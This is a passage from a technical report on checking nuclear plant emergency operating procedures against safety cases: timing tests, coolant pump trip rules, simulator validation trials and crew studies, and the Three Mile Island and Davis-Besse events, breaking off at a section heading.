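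- **A small leak with no high-pressure injection.** Here delay mattered much more. Releasing steam from the steam generators once the core outlet reached 370 °C prevented extended core damage, although the cladding might briefly exceed its limit. Waiting for the procedure for a more severe stage could bring the cladding to 1,200 °C sooner.

However, releasing steam was not always right. If the plant lost all electrical power but the primary circuit did not leak, the crew had more than ten hours to restore power. If the main pump seals leaked and the crew released no steam, they had less than five hours. The engineers concluded that crews should normally release steam only if the primary circuit was also losing water, because otherwise it could shorten the time for recovery. The EOP therefore needs a reading that shows whether the primary circuit is losing water.

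In one run, an automatic action undid a step of the procedure. For a break 33 millimetres wide, the crew could safely stop the first high-pressure pump. When they stopped the second, the water level in the pressuriser fell and an automatic signal restarted that pump. The engineers concluded that crews could reduce injection for a break of this size but could not stop all three pumps.

Two results deserve an auditor's attention. After a rupture of the main steam header, the crew had to wait to restore feedwater until the plant was cooling more slowly than 60 °C an hour. With the main pumps stopped, this took 26 minutes, but the normal feedwater reserves would run out after about 25. The plant company considered the timing adequate and mentioned the reserves only as a caution. It also concluded that crews could stop injection after a steam-line break without first checking the concentration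 of boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. That calculation assumed three pumps were injecting borated water, which is pessimistic for overfilling the circuit but optimistic for boron. The company noted that nobody had analysed the case with only one pump.

### The timing test

A calculation can show that an action works if it happens at 20 minutes. Whether people can perform it by then is a separate question. The test is:

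time available > time to detect + time to decide + time to execute + margin

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the regulator's review plan, sets out how to check that a crew would have enough time to act in an accident. The time available comes from the analysis of the plant. The company estimates the time required separately, by breaking the action into parts such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure and starting a pump. It may count only on alarms, controls and staff that would be available in that accident. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible mistake. If the difference between the two times is less than 30 minutes, the NRC looks more closely and expects at least two methods of checking the estimate before full simulator trials.

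The switchover to recirculation is a good example because the rate at which the emergency pumps empty the storage tank is easy to calculate. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the low-level alarm sounds when 460 cubic metres of water remain, and the pumps start to draw in air at 60 cubic metres. That leaves 400 cubic metres of usable water, which the pumps drain in 20 minutes at 20 cubic metres a minute.

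| | All valves work | One valve sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Notice the alarm | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Find the step and confirm that there is water to recirculate | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Move the valves | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Time required | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Margin to recover from one mistake | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 17 minutes | 23 minutes |
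| Result | Passes by 3 minutes | Fails by 3 minutes |

In the second case, a valve does not respond to its switch, and a worker needs six extra minutes to reach it and open it by hand. A crew that made no mistakes would finish two minutes before the pumps drew in air. That margin is too small to accept, because one skipped step would delay the crew by more than two minutes. At Salem 2, the company had left this kind of failure out of its trials.

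Even in the first case, the spare time falls from three minutes to one if the tank's gauge reads 40 cubic metres too high, because the alarm then comes two minutes late.

The company could raise the alarm level, but then less water would have collected in the containment when the crew switched over. Alternatively, the crew could stop one of two identical pumps four minutes after the alarm. The remaining 320 cubic metres would then last 32 minutes, giving the crew 36 minutes in all. Engineers would first have to repeat the accident calculation to check that half the flow is enough for the core. If no arrangement passes, the NRC advises considering whether to automate the action.

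An action that fails the timing test may still belong in an EOP, as long as the safety case does not rely on it. NRC's *Safety Evaluation of "BWR Owners' Group – Emergency Procedure Guidelines, Revision 4"* (1988) gives an example from boiling-water reactors, where the water boils inside the reactor vessel. Under the guidelines, the crew tries other systems if the normal system for injecting boron fails. Those systems take so long to prepare that the NRC doubted they would help, but it accepted the step as a last resort that did no harm.

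### The 30-minute convention and ANSI/ANS 58.8

WENRA's 30-minute rule applies to plant design. Accident analysts follow a matching convention and normally give no credit for human action in the first 30 minutes of a design basis accident.

Under the convention, an action at 31 minutes may still fail. If an action takes 25 minutes and must be finished within 40, the crew has to start within 15. The NRC has not set a time after which credited actions need no evaluation. Its own 30-minute figure differs from the convention because it refers to the gap between the time available for an action and the time required.

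Licensing calculations conventionally assume no human action in the first 30 minutes of an accident, but crews open the emergency operating procedure (EOP) within minutes, and their early actions can change how the accident develops. Such a calculation does not cover a crew that closes the loop valves at minute six, as the old Paks procedure might have led it to do. The early steps of an EOP therefore need their own calculations.

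NRC's *Item B-17* describes how the NRC considered a time criterion for the United States. The NRC identified the issue in 1978 and estimated the costs and benefits in 1982. It assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts during the stressful first period of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. It acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements, judging that better training, symptom-based EOPs and risk studies of each plant had met the concern.

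American engineers had an industry standard, ANSI/ANS 58.8, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The 1984 edition gave simple timing rules for the early stages of design. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, designers used them to decide whether a safety system could be left for an operator to start or had to start automatically. In an earlier version, ANS explained that the intervals were the minimum times a design must provide before analysts may credit an operator with acting, and were not a basis for action times in procedures or training.

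A company cannot cite the time intervals in the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard on manual actions as evidence that its own crew will finish in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into parts, but warns that the intervals were validated on analogue controls and may be wrong for newer control rooms. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), also covers validating, tracking and documenting time limits. A tracked record of each time limit is more useful to an auditor than a general table of intervals.

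### When to stop the reactor coolant pumps

A small leak and a ruptured steam generator tube look alike at first because primary pressure falls in both. But they require opposite treatment of the reactor coolant pumps, which drive water through the core.

In some small leaks, the crew should stop the pumps early. Running pumps keep the remaining water and steam mixed, which cools the core, but the circuit can lose more water through the hole. If the pumps stop later, perhaps because the power fails, the steam and water separate and too little water may be left to cover the fuel. Babcock & Wilcox's *Supplemental Small Break Analysis* reported that, under pessimistic licensing rules, stopping the pumps late had unacceptable consequences.

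After a tube rupture, the crew has to lower the primary pressure to stop coolant from leaking into the steam generator. It wants the pumps running because they drive the spray that lowers pressure in the pressuriser and make it less likely that steam will collect at the top of the reactor vessel. Without the pumps, the crew may have to open a relief valve, which lets out more coolant.

After the 1979 accident, the NRC recommended that the reactor coolant pumps stop automatically during a small leak until somebody found a better solution. By late 1982 it had concluded that the industry could find settings that would alert crews to stop the pumps in dangerous leaks but leave them running when they helped. The pumps had to keep running after the rupture of a single tube. NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* (1985) reviews the response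 from the owners of Westinghouse reactors.

Under their existing rule, crews had to stop the pumps when primary pressure fell to a certain setting. Pessimistic assumptions had raised that setting, which included a large allowance for error because gauges become less accurate when hot steam fills the containment. But a ruptured tube leaks into the steam generator, so conditions in the containment stay normal and a smaller allowance is enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pumps must stop before the pressure falls below 90 bar. An allowance of 15 bar puts the setting at 105 bar, while the 5 bar appropriate to normal conditions puts it at 95 bar. If a tube rupture lowers the pressure to 100 bar, a crew following the pessimistic setting will stop pumps that it needs.

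The owners proposed three alternatives, and each plant would choose the one that best separated the two accidents:

- Keep the pressure rule, but use the smaller allowance while the containment is normal.
- Stop the pumps when the coolant is about to boil, since they can safely run until then.
- Compare the primary pressure with the actual pressure in the steam generators. The old rule assumed a fixed steam pressure, and the real one may be much lower.

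The owners also calculated how long a crew could take to stop the pumps. In calculations that followed the licensing rules, every Westinghouse plant met its limits if the crew stopped the pumps within two minutes of reaching the setting. In realistic calculations, the crew could stop them at any time, and the cladding reached at most 1,255 °F (about 680 °C), far below the limit of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The owners concluded that the plants did not need an automatic stop. From the realistic calculations, they also concluded that the EOPs needed no special steps for a crew that had not stopped the pumps in time.

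The NRC accepted all this but doubted the precision of the numbers. It thought the alternatives might only barely keep the pumps running after a tube rupture at some plants, and that the pressure rule would help least. Each company had to allow for uncertainty in the calculations when choosing an alternative. Stopping the pumps needlessly is tolerable because licensing analyses do not assume that they are available, as NRC's *Issue 9* points out. The crew has a harder recovery but still has the safety systems.

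### Blocking automatic depressurisation

In boiling-water reactors, EOPs sometimes require crews to prevent automatic depressurisation. After a small leak, the pressure in the reactor vessel may stay too high for the low-pressure emergency pumps to inject water. A single high-pressure system can inject water in this case. If it fails, the automatic depressurisation system opens valves that release steam into a pool of water, and the pressure drops until the low-pressure pumps can inject. The licensing analysis credits automatic depressurisation as the backup to the high-pressure system.

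NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a recent review of the depressurisation system's instruments, lists the conditions that trigger the system. The water level must be low, and either the pressure in the drywell (the part of the containment around the vessel) must be high or a bypass timer must have run out. At least one low-pressure pump must also be running, and a delay timer must have finished. The delay gives the crew time to see whether the high-pressure system is restoring the water level. They can then let the valves open, restart the timer or block the depressurisation system. Sudden depressurisation is one of the most severe strains on the vessel, so the crew has good reason to avoid it when the water level is recovering.

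The designers therefore expected people to intervene. The BWR Owners' Group's *Evaluation of NUREG-0737 Item II.K.3.18* (1982) evaluates several changes to the logic of the automatic depressurisation system, some of which included a switch for blocking it by hand. Under the guidelines that the NRC reviewed in 1988, crews are to prevent automatic depressurisation in two situations.

In the first case, the timer has started but the crew can keep the water above the top of the fuel, so the crew resets the timer. At plants without a blocking switch, the crew has to do this repeatedly. That is a nuisance, but if the crew gets distracted, the timer runs out and the valves open, whereas at a plant with a switch the system would stay blocked.

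In the second, the control rods have failed to shut the reactor down and the crew is injecting boron instead. Depressurisation would let the low-pressure pumps pour in large amounts of cold, boron-free water. The cold and the diluted boron would both speed up the chain reaction. The NRC warned that the surge in power could cause substantial core damage, and judged it appropriate to block the system.

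The NRC replied more broadly that following the guidelines in a badly degraded plant does not guarantee strict conformance with the plant's technical specifications or "other licensing bases". By then the plant has already gone beyond those specifications, and a safe recovery matters most. But the NRC did not give companies a general exemption. It told each one to make sure that the new guidelines would not affect its licensing bases. It gave the example of plants whose safety analysis relied on a system for diluting hydrogen in the containment. The guidelines might not adequately address that system, so those plants needed additional procedures or a justification for the difference.

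This is persuasive for a failed shutdown, because the licensing analysis of a small leak assumes that the control rods have gone in. It is less complete for the first situation, where the rods are in and the crew has only taken over a decision from the automatic system. If the high-pressure system fails ten minutes after the crew blocks depressurisation, somebody has to notice and open the valves by hand. The guidelines contain instructions for emergency depressurisation, but an auditor should still ask for a calculation of this sequence and apply the timing test to the manual action.

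### Ranking actions by risk

Probabilistic risk assessment helps engineers choose which of a plant's emergency actions to study most closely, since there may be hundreds. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They then work out which combinations of equipment failure and human error would damage the reactor core, and multiply the probabilities.

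A hypothetical plant would suffer core damage 20 times in a million years of operation. Small leaks happen once in 1,000 years, and crews fail to complete the switchover to recirculation once in 100 attempts, so this sequence causes 10 of the 20. The plant also loses its normal feedwater once in 10 years. Emergency feedwater then fails once in 10,000 times, and the crew fails at feed and bleed once in 10 attempts, so this sequence causes 1 more. Other accidents cause the remaining 9.

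| Action | Core damage per million years if the crew never fails | If the crew always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switchover to recirculation | 10 | 1,010 |
| Feed and bleed | 19 | 29 |

Feed and bleed is less reliable than the switchover, but the switchover has a far larger effect on risk. Making the switchover perfect would halve the risk, an effect analysts measure as risk reduction worth. Letting it deteriorate would raise the risk drastically, which they measure as risk achievement worth. Changes to that part of the emergency operating procedure therefore deserve the closest review.

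The ranking is reliable only if the error rates behind it are accurate. Multiplying probabilities also assumes that errors are independent, but a crew that has misread the situation may fail at several actions in a row, so analysts raise the later error rates. *Benefits and Lessons Learned from PRA / Operations Interface at Nuclear Power Plants* (LaBarge, Ritter and Dolan, 2022) reports that operators at an industry workshop thought the usual adjustments were probably too pessimistic. The operators may be right, but the workshop belonged to a group of plant owners, and a smaller adjustment would lower the calculated risk without changing anything at the plant. A regulator should ask for evidence from trials before accepting a smaller adjustment.

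LaBarge and colleagues' advice on procedures is easier to endorse. They recommend that risk analysts review every change to the procedures behind their estimates before the company issues it, unless the change is simple editing. The analysts would look for effects on timing, critical steps and the cues that prompt a crew to act.

Ranking actions by risk should not replace the safety case's list of credited actions. Earlier versions of the NRC's guidance focused on the actions that matter most for risk. The NRC later widened the guidance because experience showed that other actions, credited in the design analyses, needed similar review.

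### What calculation cannot show

Engineers can calculate only the accidents they think of, and they cannot run all of those. Combining 20 faults with 10 possible equipment failures and 5 possible timings of the crew's action would take 1,000 runs, compared with about 50 at Paks. In its 1988 review, the NRC expected that operating experience would "almost certainly" reveal situations that the boiling-water guidelines did not cover. Risk assessment has the same gap, because the total risk leaves out any accident sequence that nobody has listed.

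Accident calculations also greatly simplify the crew's behavior. Each action is a line of input with a time beside it, so the correct valve might open fully at exactly 20 minutes. The simulated crew doesn't misread a gauge, argue about the procedure or turn the wrong switch unless an engineer includes that mistake.

A sound calculation can still produce an instruction that is hard to carry out. In an earlier revision of the boiling-water reactor guidelines, if a reactor failed to shut down, the crew was to reduce its power by lowering the water level, but only to the top of the fuel. Crews would have struggled to hold the water at exactly that level, so Revision 4 gave them a range.

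## Simulator trials with control-room crews

A full-scope simulator is a working copy of a plant's control room, connected to a computer that calculates how the plant would respond to each switch the crew turns. Engineers can use it to observe when a crew reaches a step in an emergency operating procedure (EOP), whether the crew performs the step correctly, and how long the step takes. In accident calculations, they have to assume all three.

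### A validation exercise from start to finish

The Krško plant, a pressurised water reactor in Slovenia, revised its EOPs to use new equipment for accidents beyond its design basis. The plant company asked Tecnatom, a Spanish engineering firm, to review and validate twenty of the procedures. *Experiences in Systematic Approach to Procedures Validation in Simulator* (Moyano de las Heras, Arroyo Zapata and Hervás Martín, 2021), written by Tecnatom staff, describes the work.

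Tecnatom's reviewers began on paper, checking the wording against industry guidelines and then listing every new task and the people, information and tools it needed. The plant chose a set of accident scenarios, and the reviewers drew a diagram for each one, with a column for each person and a timeline down the side. The diagram showed which procedure the crew would be using and roughly how long each task would take. One diagram covers about 50 minutes of a loss of electrical power combined with a leak and no emergency injection. It includes four operators and three firefighters working outside the control room.

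A diagram like this can reveal conflicts before anyone enters the simulator, such as two procedures that both need the same technician 25 minutes into the accident. At Krško, the reviewers were concerned about heavy workload at certain steps, too few people for demanding work out in the plant, coordination between the plant and the control room, and the timed actions with the least margin. They then watched for these problems in the simulator.

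Two shifts of licensed operators ran the scenarios. Observers noted the path each shift took through the procedures, the time of each important action, and any step that the shift left out or got wrong. The simulator recorded the main plant readings. Afterwards the operators filled in questionnaires, and the reviewers used these and their own notes to judge workload, teamwork and whether the operators had understood the state of the plant. The exercise had four pass criteria:

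- The main plant readings are stable within their operating ranges or moving as expected.
- The procedures bring the crew to the expected end state in a reasonable sequence and time, without major problems.
- The crew uses the new equipment correctly, and the equipment makes the job safer, easier and simpler than before.
- The crew completes every time-critical and time-sensitive action within its prescribed time.

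The shifts met the criteria in every scenario. The fourth criterion matters most for the safety case because, in the nuclear industry, the limits on time-critical actions usually come from the safety analysis. The second is weaker because its standard was Tecnatom's own diagram, which the reviewers revised when a shift took a different path or needed longer than they had estimated. They looked for the cause of each deviation, but the word "reasonable" leaves much to their judgment. The trials were also better evidence about the control room than about the rest of the plant. The plant company supplied estimated times for the local work, and the reviewers used analysis to judge whether there were enough people to do it.

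The result also depends on the choice of scenarios. Operations Engineering, Inc.'s *Emergency Operating Procedure Validation Program Plan* (1986), written for the Nine Mile Point 1 boiling-water reactor in New York State, gives a method for choosing them. The planners first identified each major path through the EOPs, with its branches. They worked out which plant readings would lead a crew down each path, then invented faults that would produce those readings. They wanted the scenarios to cover every major section of the EOPs, and to include steps that need judgement, steps that people had misread before, and accidents that had worried the industry.

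This produced 25 scenarios. In one, the plant loses all its feedwater and a relief valve sticks open. Both outside power lines and both diesel generators then fail, so the crew has to cool the core with steam.

The method covers the procedures well, but because the planners choose faults to fit the paths, they are unlikely to discover a fault that fits no path. Somebody checking the EOPs against a safety case should also simulate each accident in the safety analysis and see where the procedures lead the crew.

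Under the Nine Mile Point plan, one normal shift was to run the scenarios over three days, after a course on the new emergency operating procedures. An evaluator would compare each action with the expected one and record any deviation, such as a skipped step, a wrong decision or an ignored caution. Every discrepancy would get a number and its own report. Engineers would then have to propose a change to the procedure or the training, or justify in writing why none was needed. These records let an auditor see which problems the company knew about and why it left some uncorrected. However, the plan's criteria require only that staff can act "at the proper time", while the Krško criteria require each action to fall within a prescribed time limit.

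### The dispute over acting without a diagnosis

A validation exercise mostly tests whether crews can follow the procedures. There is an older disagreement about whether following them is enough.

Supporters of symptom-based procedures argue that a crew can restore the plant's safety functions without knowing what went wrong. The procedure's writers had months to think and could run calculations, whereas the crew has minutes and may be frightened. A crew that must diagnose the fault first can also get the diagnosis wrong and stick to it, and a procedure that keeps sending the crew back to the readings limits the harm from that mistake. On this view, an emergency operating procedure has to prevent core damage in every fault, even if its response to some faults isn't the best possible.

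The human factors community takes the opposing view, according to Massaiu's *Critical features of emergency procedures*, that crews still have to work out what is happening. Some steps mean different things depending on why a reading has changed. Falling pressure in a steam generator, for example, may come from a broken steam line or from the crew's own efforts to cool the plant. Procedure writers also can't foresee the order in which every symptom will appear. A crew with no idea of the cause may not notice that a step will undo its earlier work, that it is repeating the same steps, or that it is too early to stop injecting water. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, points out that real events have also gone beyond the EOPs and that operators then made their own decisions.

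In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed 38 simulator runs by crews from two American plants. Between 8 and 11 crews took part in each of four scenarios. In two of the scenarios, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment. In the other two, the plant lost all its feedwater while a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked. The researchers designed the scenarios to require judgement, so the results show how crews cope with such situations but not how often they occur.

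| Where the procedure did not fit | Crews that faced it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A step said to "identify and isolate" a leak but not how | 11 | 8 found one explanation for all the symptoms |
| No written transition led to the procedure for this leak, because the symptom appeared too late | 8 | 3 consulted that procedure anyway |
| A step required steam generator pressure to be "stable or increasing", but it was falling | 12 | 9 put this down to their own cooling of the plant and moved on |
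| A step told crews to close the feedwater valves that they had opened to restore cooling | 8 | All 8 skipped the step |
| A step called for emergency injection at a low pressure that cooling alone could cause | 7 | All 7 skipped the step, but 2 of them had a real leak |

The feedwater valve case is the best evidence for the second view. Just after crews had restored cooling by an unusual route, the emergency operating procedure (EOP) returned them to a general procedure written for an ordinary shutdown. If they had followed it literally, all eight crews would have lost feedwater again. The background document for the EOPs covers this situation and instructs operators to use their judgement.

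Neither literal compliance nor crew judgement was reliable at the injection step. Literal compliance would have started emergency injection in seven runs, of which only two needed it. Injecting when there was no leak could have delayed the plant's recovery or even caused it to lose feedwater. The crews' judgement was wrong only in the two runs that needed injection, where they attributed the low pressure to cooling. One of these crews started injection later, when a different criterion was met. The other had not started it by the end of the run, but its supervisor was working almost alone, because colleagues who knew the scenario could only pass on readings.

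Crews sometimes had to judge the route through the EOPs as well as the individual steps. In one run, water was injected almost exactly as fast as it leaked out. The readings met the exit conditions of two procedures in turn, so the crew kept moving back and forth between them. The crew's technical adviser recognised the loop and looked for a way out. Another crew reached the step for moving to the cooldown procedure, which required the water level to be falling. The level was rising slightly, but the supervisor decided to move to that procedure anyway.

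Roth and colleagues concede that, in these scenarios, crews that followed the emergency operating procedures by rote would eventually have reached actions that prevented severe core damage, though conditions would have become much worse first. About one crew in ten failed to identify the problem, and the plant stayed safe even in those cases.

That concession only partly settles the question, because a safety case usually claims more than an undamaged core. It may also claim that the crew isolates a leak within 30 minutes or releases almost no radioactive steam. For claims with a time limit, the evidence favours the second view, because crews often needed some understanding of the fault to act early enough, though not always a complete or correct diagnosis.

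### When the instruments were wrong

The Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, has run many of the later experiments. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, counts more than 250 simulator runs with 60 crews since 2006.

In a 2014 study that Bye summarises, Massaiu and Holmgren gave American operators emergencies with several malfunctions, unreliable instruments and gaps in the EOPs. Every crew responded inappropriately at some point, and such responses occurred in every scenario. Crews released radioactive steam that they could have kept in, stopped pumps too late to prevent damage, or made too little effort to find a leak outside the containment. Those that followed the procedures strictly generally did worse than the others. This is strong evidence against relying on compliance alone in a complicated accident, but it has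 little bearing on ordinary accidents, where the EOPs fit much better.

Another Halden experiment compared simple and complicated versions of the same accident. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports the results for 14 crews that faced a ruptured steam generator tube and 10 that faced a total loss of feedwater.

In the complicated tube rupture, a steam line broke at the same time and the radiation instruments that normally reveal a rupture gave no signal. The crews had to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. According to Bye, most of the successful crews got to the right procedure by noticing that the water level in one steam generator was rising and working out why, rather than by following a written transfer condition.

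Later in the same scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crew tried to close it. For half the crews, the indicator correctly showed the valve open, and all of them ordered the backup valve closed within five minutes. For the other half, the indicator wrongly showed it closed, and ordering the backup valve closed was one of the two hardest actions in the tube-rupture trials. Both groups faced the same accident, so the false reading very largely explains the difference. Symptom-based procedures make crews especially dependent on indicator readings.

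In the loss-of-feedwater scenario, crews were to start feed and bleed when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. In the complicated version, two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12 per cent while the steam generators boiled dry, so the readings never met the criterion. All ten crews still started feed and bleed within 25 minutes of the steam generators drying out, although some missed the target of starting before then. This shows that a crew can recover when a criterion fails, but it doesn't prove that the crews realised the gauges were faulty, because high reactor pressure was a second written reason to start.

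This is a problem for computerised procedures. A computer that applied the 12 per cent rule to the same gauges would have waited indefinitely, unless its designers had given it another criterion or a way to detect the fault. One that applied "stable or increasing" literally would have sent nine of Roth and colleagues' crews back to the start of a procedure. ONR wants the computer and the operator to reach the same result, but in these trials operators often reached a good result because they did not apply the step as written. Before automating a step, designers should check what crews did with it in the simulator, including when they ignored it.

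Whether a display is digital may matter less than the task. Bye reports that Massaiu and Fernandes compared errors on digital and conventional displays in 2017, using short questions about plant readings. The kind of task, such as checking or calculating a value, affected the error rate more than the kind of display. Each question took less than 20 seconds and was not part of an accident scenario, so the results can't show how a crew would use a computerised EOP under pressure.

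### Predicted and observed errors

Safety cases often include a probability that the crew will fail at an action. Specialists estimate it with human reliability analysis, which starts from a basic error rate for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and time pressure. The Halden trials tested these estimates. Thirteen teams of analysts received descriptions of the scenarios and predicted how the crews would perform, without seeing the results.

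Even without the highest and lowest estimates, the predictions for the same action differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. Most methods ranked the actions in roughly the right order of difficulty, but many teams underestimated the failure probability of the hardest actions. A follow-up study with four crews at an American plant's simulator found the same optimism about hard actions. Bye attributes many of the mistakes to analysts who had not worked through the scenario closely enough to see where the procedure would stop helping the crew.

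Many analysts were too pessimistic in assuming that a crew that had failed to start feed and bleed in time would probably fail again. The crews in the complicated scenario started it shortly afterwards. This gives some support to the operators at LaBarge and colleagues' workshop, who thought that the usual adjustments for repeated errors were too harsh. But the result comes from only ten crews and one action, for which the cues grew stronger over time, so it would not justify a smaller adjustment across a whole plant.

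The trials also defined failure more strictly than most risk assessments do, and some crews counted as failures completed the task later. A safety case therefore cannot use the trials' failure rates directly. Still, a low predicted error rate for a difficult action is suspect if nobody has watched crews attempt it.

### Variation between crews

Crews can all follow a procedure and still respond differently. Savioja, Norros and colleagues found this among twelve professional crews in one simulated accident (*Identifying resilience in proceduralised accident management activity of NPP operating crews*). In the Halden comparison, small differences between crews' first actions changed the state of the plant and the timing of later alarms, so two crews that began with the same fault could soon face different conditions and be using different procedures.

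Some of the variation comes from what people happen to notice. In one of Roth and colleagues' leak scenarios, 5 of the 11 crews noticed an early alarm from the low-pressure cooling system, and 4 of those 5 soon identified a problem there. Of the 6 that missed the alarm, 4 did not find the problem until an instructor, playing a worker in another building, phoned with a strong clue.

One crew missed the alarm, got no such call and found the leak anyway. Its progress after the reactor shut down was slow but sensible:

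| Minutes after shutdown | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| 16 | Moved to the procedure for a loss of coolant |
| 29 | Reached the step telling it to identify and isolate the leak |
| 34 | Agreed to close off the pump seals, its first suspect |
| 36 | Saw that the leak was continuing |
| 40 | Found the missed alarm on a printout |
| 41 | Suggested that water was flowing backwards through leaking valves |
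| 45 | Called the duty manager before isolating the system |

The crew spent most of this time consulting drawings, testing a wrong idea, and checking that closing each valve would do no harm. An estimate that allowed only for reading the steps and turning the switches would have missed that work. These are good habits, and a safety case has to allow time for them. Other crews were also reluctant to act without written instructions. Ten of the 11 crews considered isolating the leaking system, but 4 of those put it off, 3 because they had no procedure for it.

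Bye describes a Halden experiment in which Braarud and Johansson rated how well crews consulted each other, shared leadership and thought beyond the procedure. Crews with high ratings reached a diagnosis sooner in complicated scenarios, but not in standard training scenarios. A company that times its crews only in standard scenarios may therefore not discover which ones will be slow in a complicated accident. It should also compare the time available with the time its slowest crews take, since some crews may finish too late even when the average is fast enough.

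### How far simulator results can be trusted

Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The crews in Roth and colleagues' study knew that the two events they faced were part of a research project, though most did not know what would happen. At Nine Mile Point, operators were to face up to nine scenarios in a day, immediately after training on the new EOPs. A crew on an uneventful night shift, months after its last training session, will probably take longer to believe an alarm. Response times measured in simulators probably underestimate how long crews would take in the first few minutes of a real accident.

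Most trials end before fatigue becomes important. Bye reports that after the first hour of an emergency, the procedures tend to fit the situation less well as the crew is getting tired. In the Halden scenarios, briefings and discussions worsened with fatigue and complexity.

The number of crews is always small. If crews fail at an action one time in five, two shifts, as at Krško, would still both succeed 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Fourteen crews would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time, so a trial of that size would probably reveal the problem. But it could not confirm the much lower error rates often claimed in safety cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail less than once in 100 attempts, a company would need about 300 successes in a row. Small trials are therefore much better at exposing a bad procedure, since several failures among a few crews are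 strong evidence, than at showing that a procedure is good.

Finally, a simulator can show only the faults that its programmers have modelled, which is why Salem 2 had no trial of its stuck valve. The usual substitute is a talk-through, in which operators describe and demonstrate what they would do. The Nine Mile Point plan used talk-throughs in 5 of its 25 scenarios, including one in which the pool of water beneath the reactor ran low. *Validation of EOPs/FRGs Procedures Using LOHS Scenario* (Konjarek, Vuković and Bajs, 2013) describes desk-top exercises as another alternative to the full-scope simulator. Such exercises can reveal a missing instruction or an impossible sequence, but they are poor evidence of timing, because nobody has to find a valve or wait for it to open.

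## Nuclear accidents in which action came before diagnosis

Because nobody chooses the fault in a real accident, an investigation can reveal mismatches that document audits, calculations and simulator trials missed. In each of the five events below, people or equipment acted on an instruction or built-in rule before anyone understood the fault, and the action worsened the plant's condition or risked doing so.

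### Three Mile Island 2

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. Less heat could leave the primary circuit, so its pressure rose. As intended, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

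The falling pressure soon started emergency injection, the right response to a leak. Within minutes the crew stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other because the pressuriser seemed to be filling up, and much of the core later melted.

The crew's training explains this decision. If water fills the pressuriser and leaves no cushion of steam, a small change in volume can make the pressure jump, so crews learned never to let injection fill it. Derivan, who was a shift supervisor at a sister plant, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that operators who broke the rules on controlling injection would fail the certification exam set by the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox.

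The level gauge measured only the water in the pressuriser, but crews used it to judge how much water the whole circuit held. That works for most leaks, because the pressuriser drains along with everything else. When the hole is at the top of the pressuriser, steam rushes out, the pressure falls, and water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil. The new steam displaces water into the pressuriser, so the level there rises while the circuit is losing water.

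The safety case for a small leak depended on injection continuing. More than a year before the accident, Dunn (1978), who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, explained why in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*. Full flow had to continue from the automatic start until injection alone could carry off the reactor's heat. Nobody could give a fixed time for this, because the pumps deliver less water at higher pressure, so a flow that was once sufficient could later become too small. The crews' rule let them cut injection much earlier, based on one gauge.

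### The warning from Davis-Besse in 1977

Dunn was writing about an incident on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, near Toledo, Ohio. It also began with a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that stuck open. The crew stopped injection when the pressuriser level rose. Derivan, who was in charge of the shift, writes that all five licensed operators involved took part in the decision or went along with it. The two events were almost identical for about twenty minutes, until Derivan realised what was happening and the crew recovered the plant.

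Dunn noted that the plant was running at extremely low power with almost new fuel, so there was little decay heat. The circuit still lost water during the 20 to 30 minutes without injection. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, and the fuel possibly damaged, if the plant had been at full power with older fuel.

Another engineer at the company, Kelly, had raised the problem before Dunn. Derivan discusses Kelly's memo and a reply to it. On 1 November 1977 Kelly described the crew's action, asked colleagues for their thoughts and suggested guidelines. Nine days later another engineer, Walters, replied that the crew had responded correctly given its training. Walters and the training department both assumed that pressure and pressuriser level would move in the same direction during a leak, although the Davis-Besse crew had just seen them move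 in opposite directions.

Dunn's memo of 9 February 1978 proposed a specific rule. Crews should stop high-pressure injection in only two situations:

- The low-pressure pumps are delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and have done so steadily for a period such as ten minutes.
- The pressure has returned to its normal operating value, and the water leaving the core is no hotter than normal.

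A crew that met both parts of the second condition would know that the coolant was liquid, which the level gauge could not show. At the normal pressure of about 150 bar, water boils at a little over 340 °C, and Dunn's upper limit for the temperature was about 332 °C. Babcock & Wilcox had still not given the plants this rule when the accident happened.

According to NRC's *Report of Special Review Group, Office of Inspection and Enforcement* (1979), a consultant to the agency's advisory committee and some of its staff, as well as the Babcock & Wilcox engineers, had noticed that these reactors did not behave as expected. Nobody put their observations together. The review group thought that the Three Mile Island crew might well have understood the plant's response if these people had been in proper contact.

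### Procedures, training and blame

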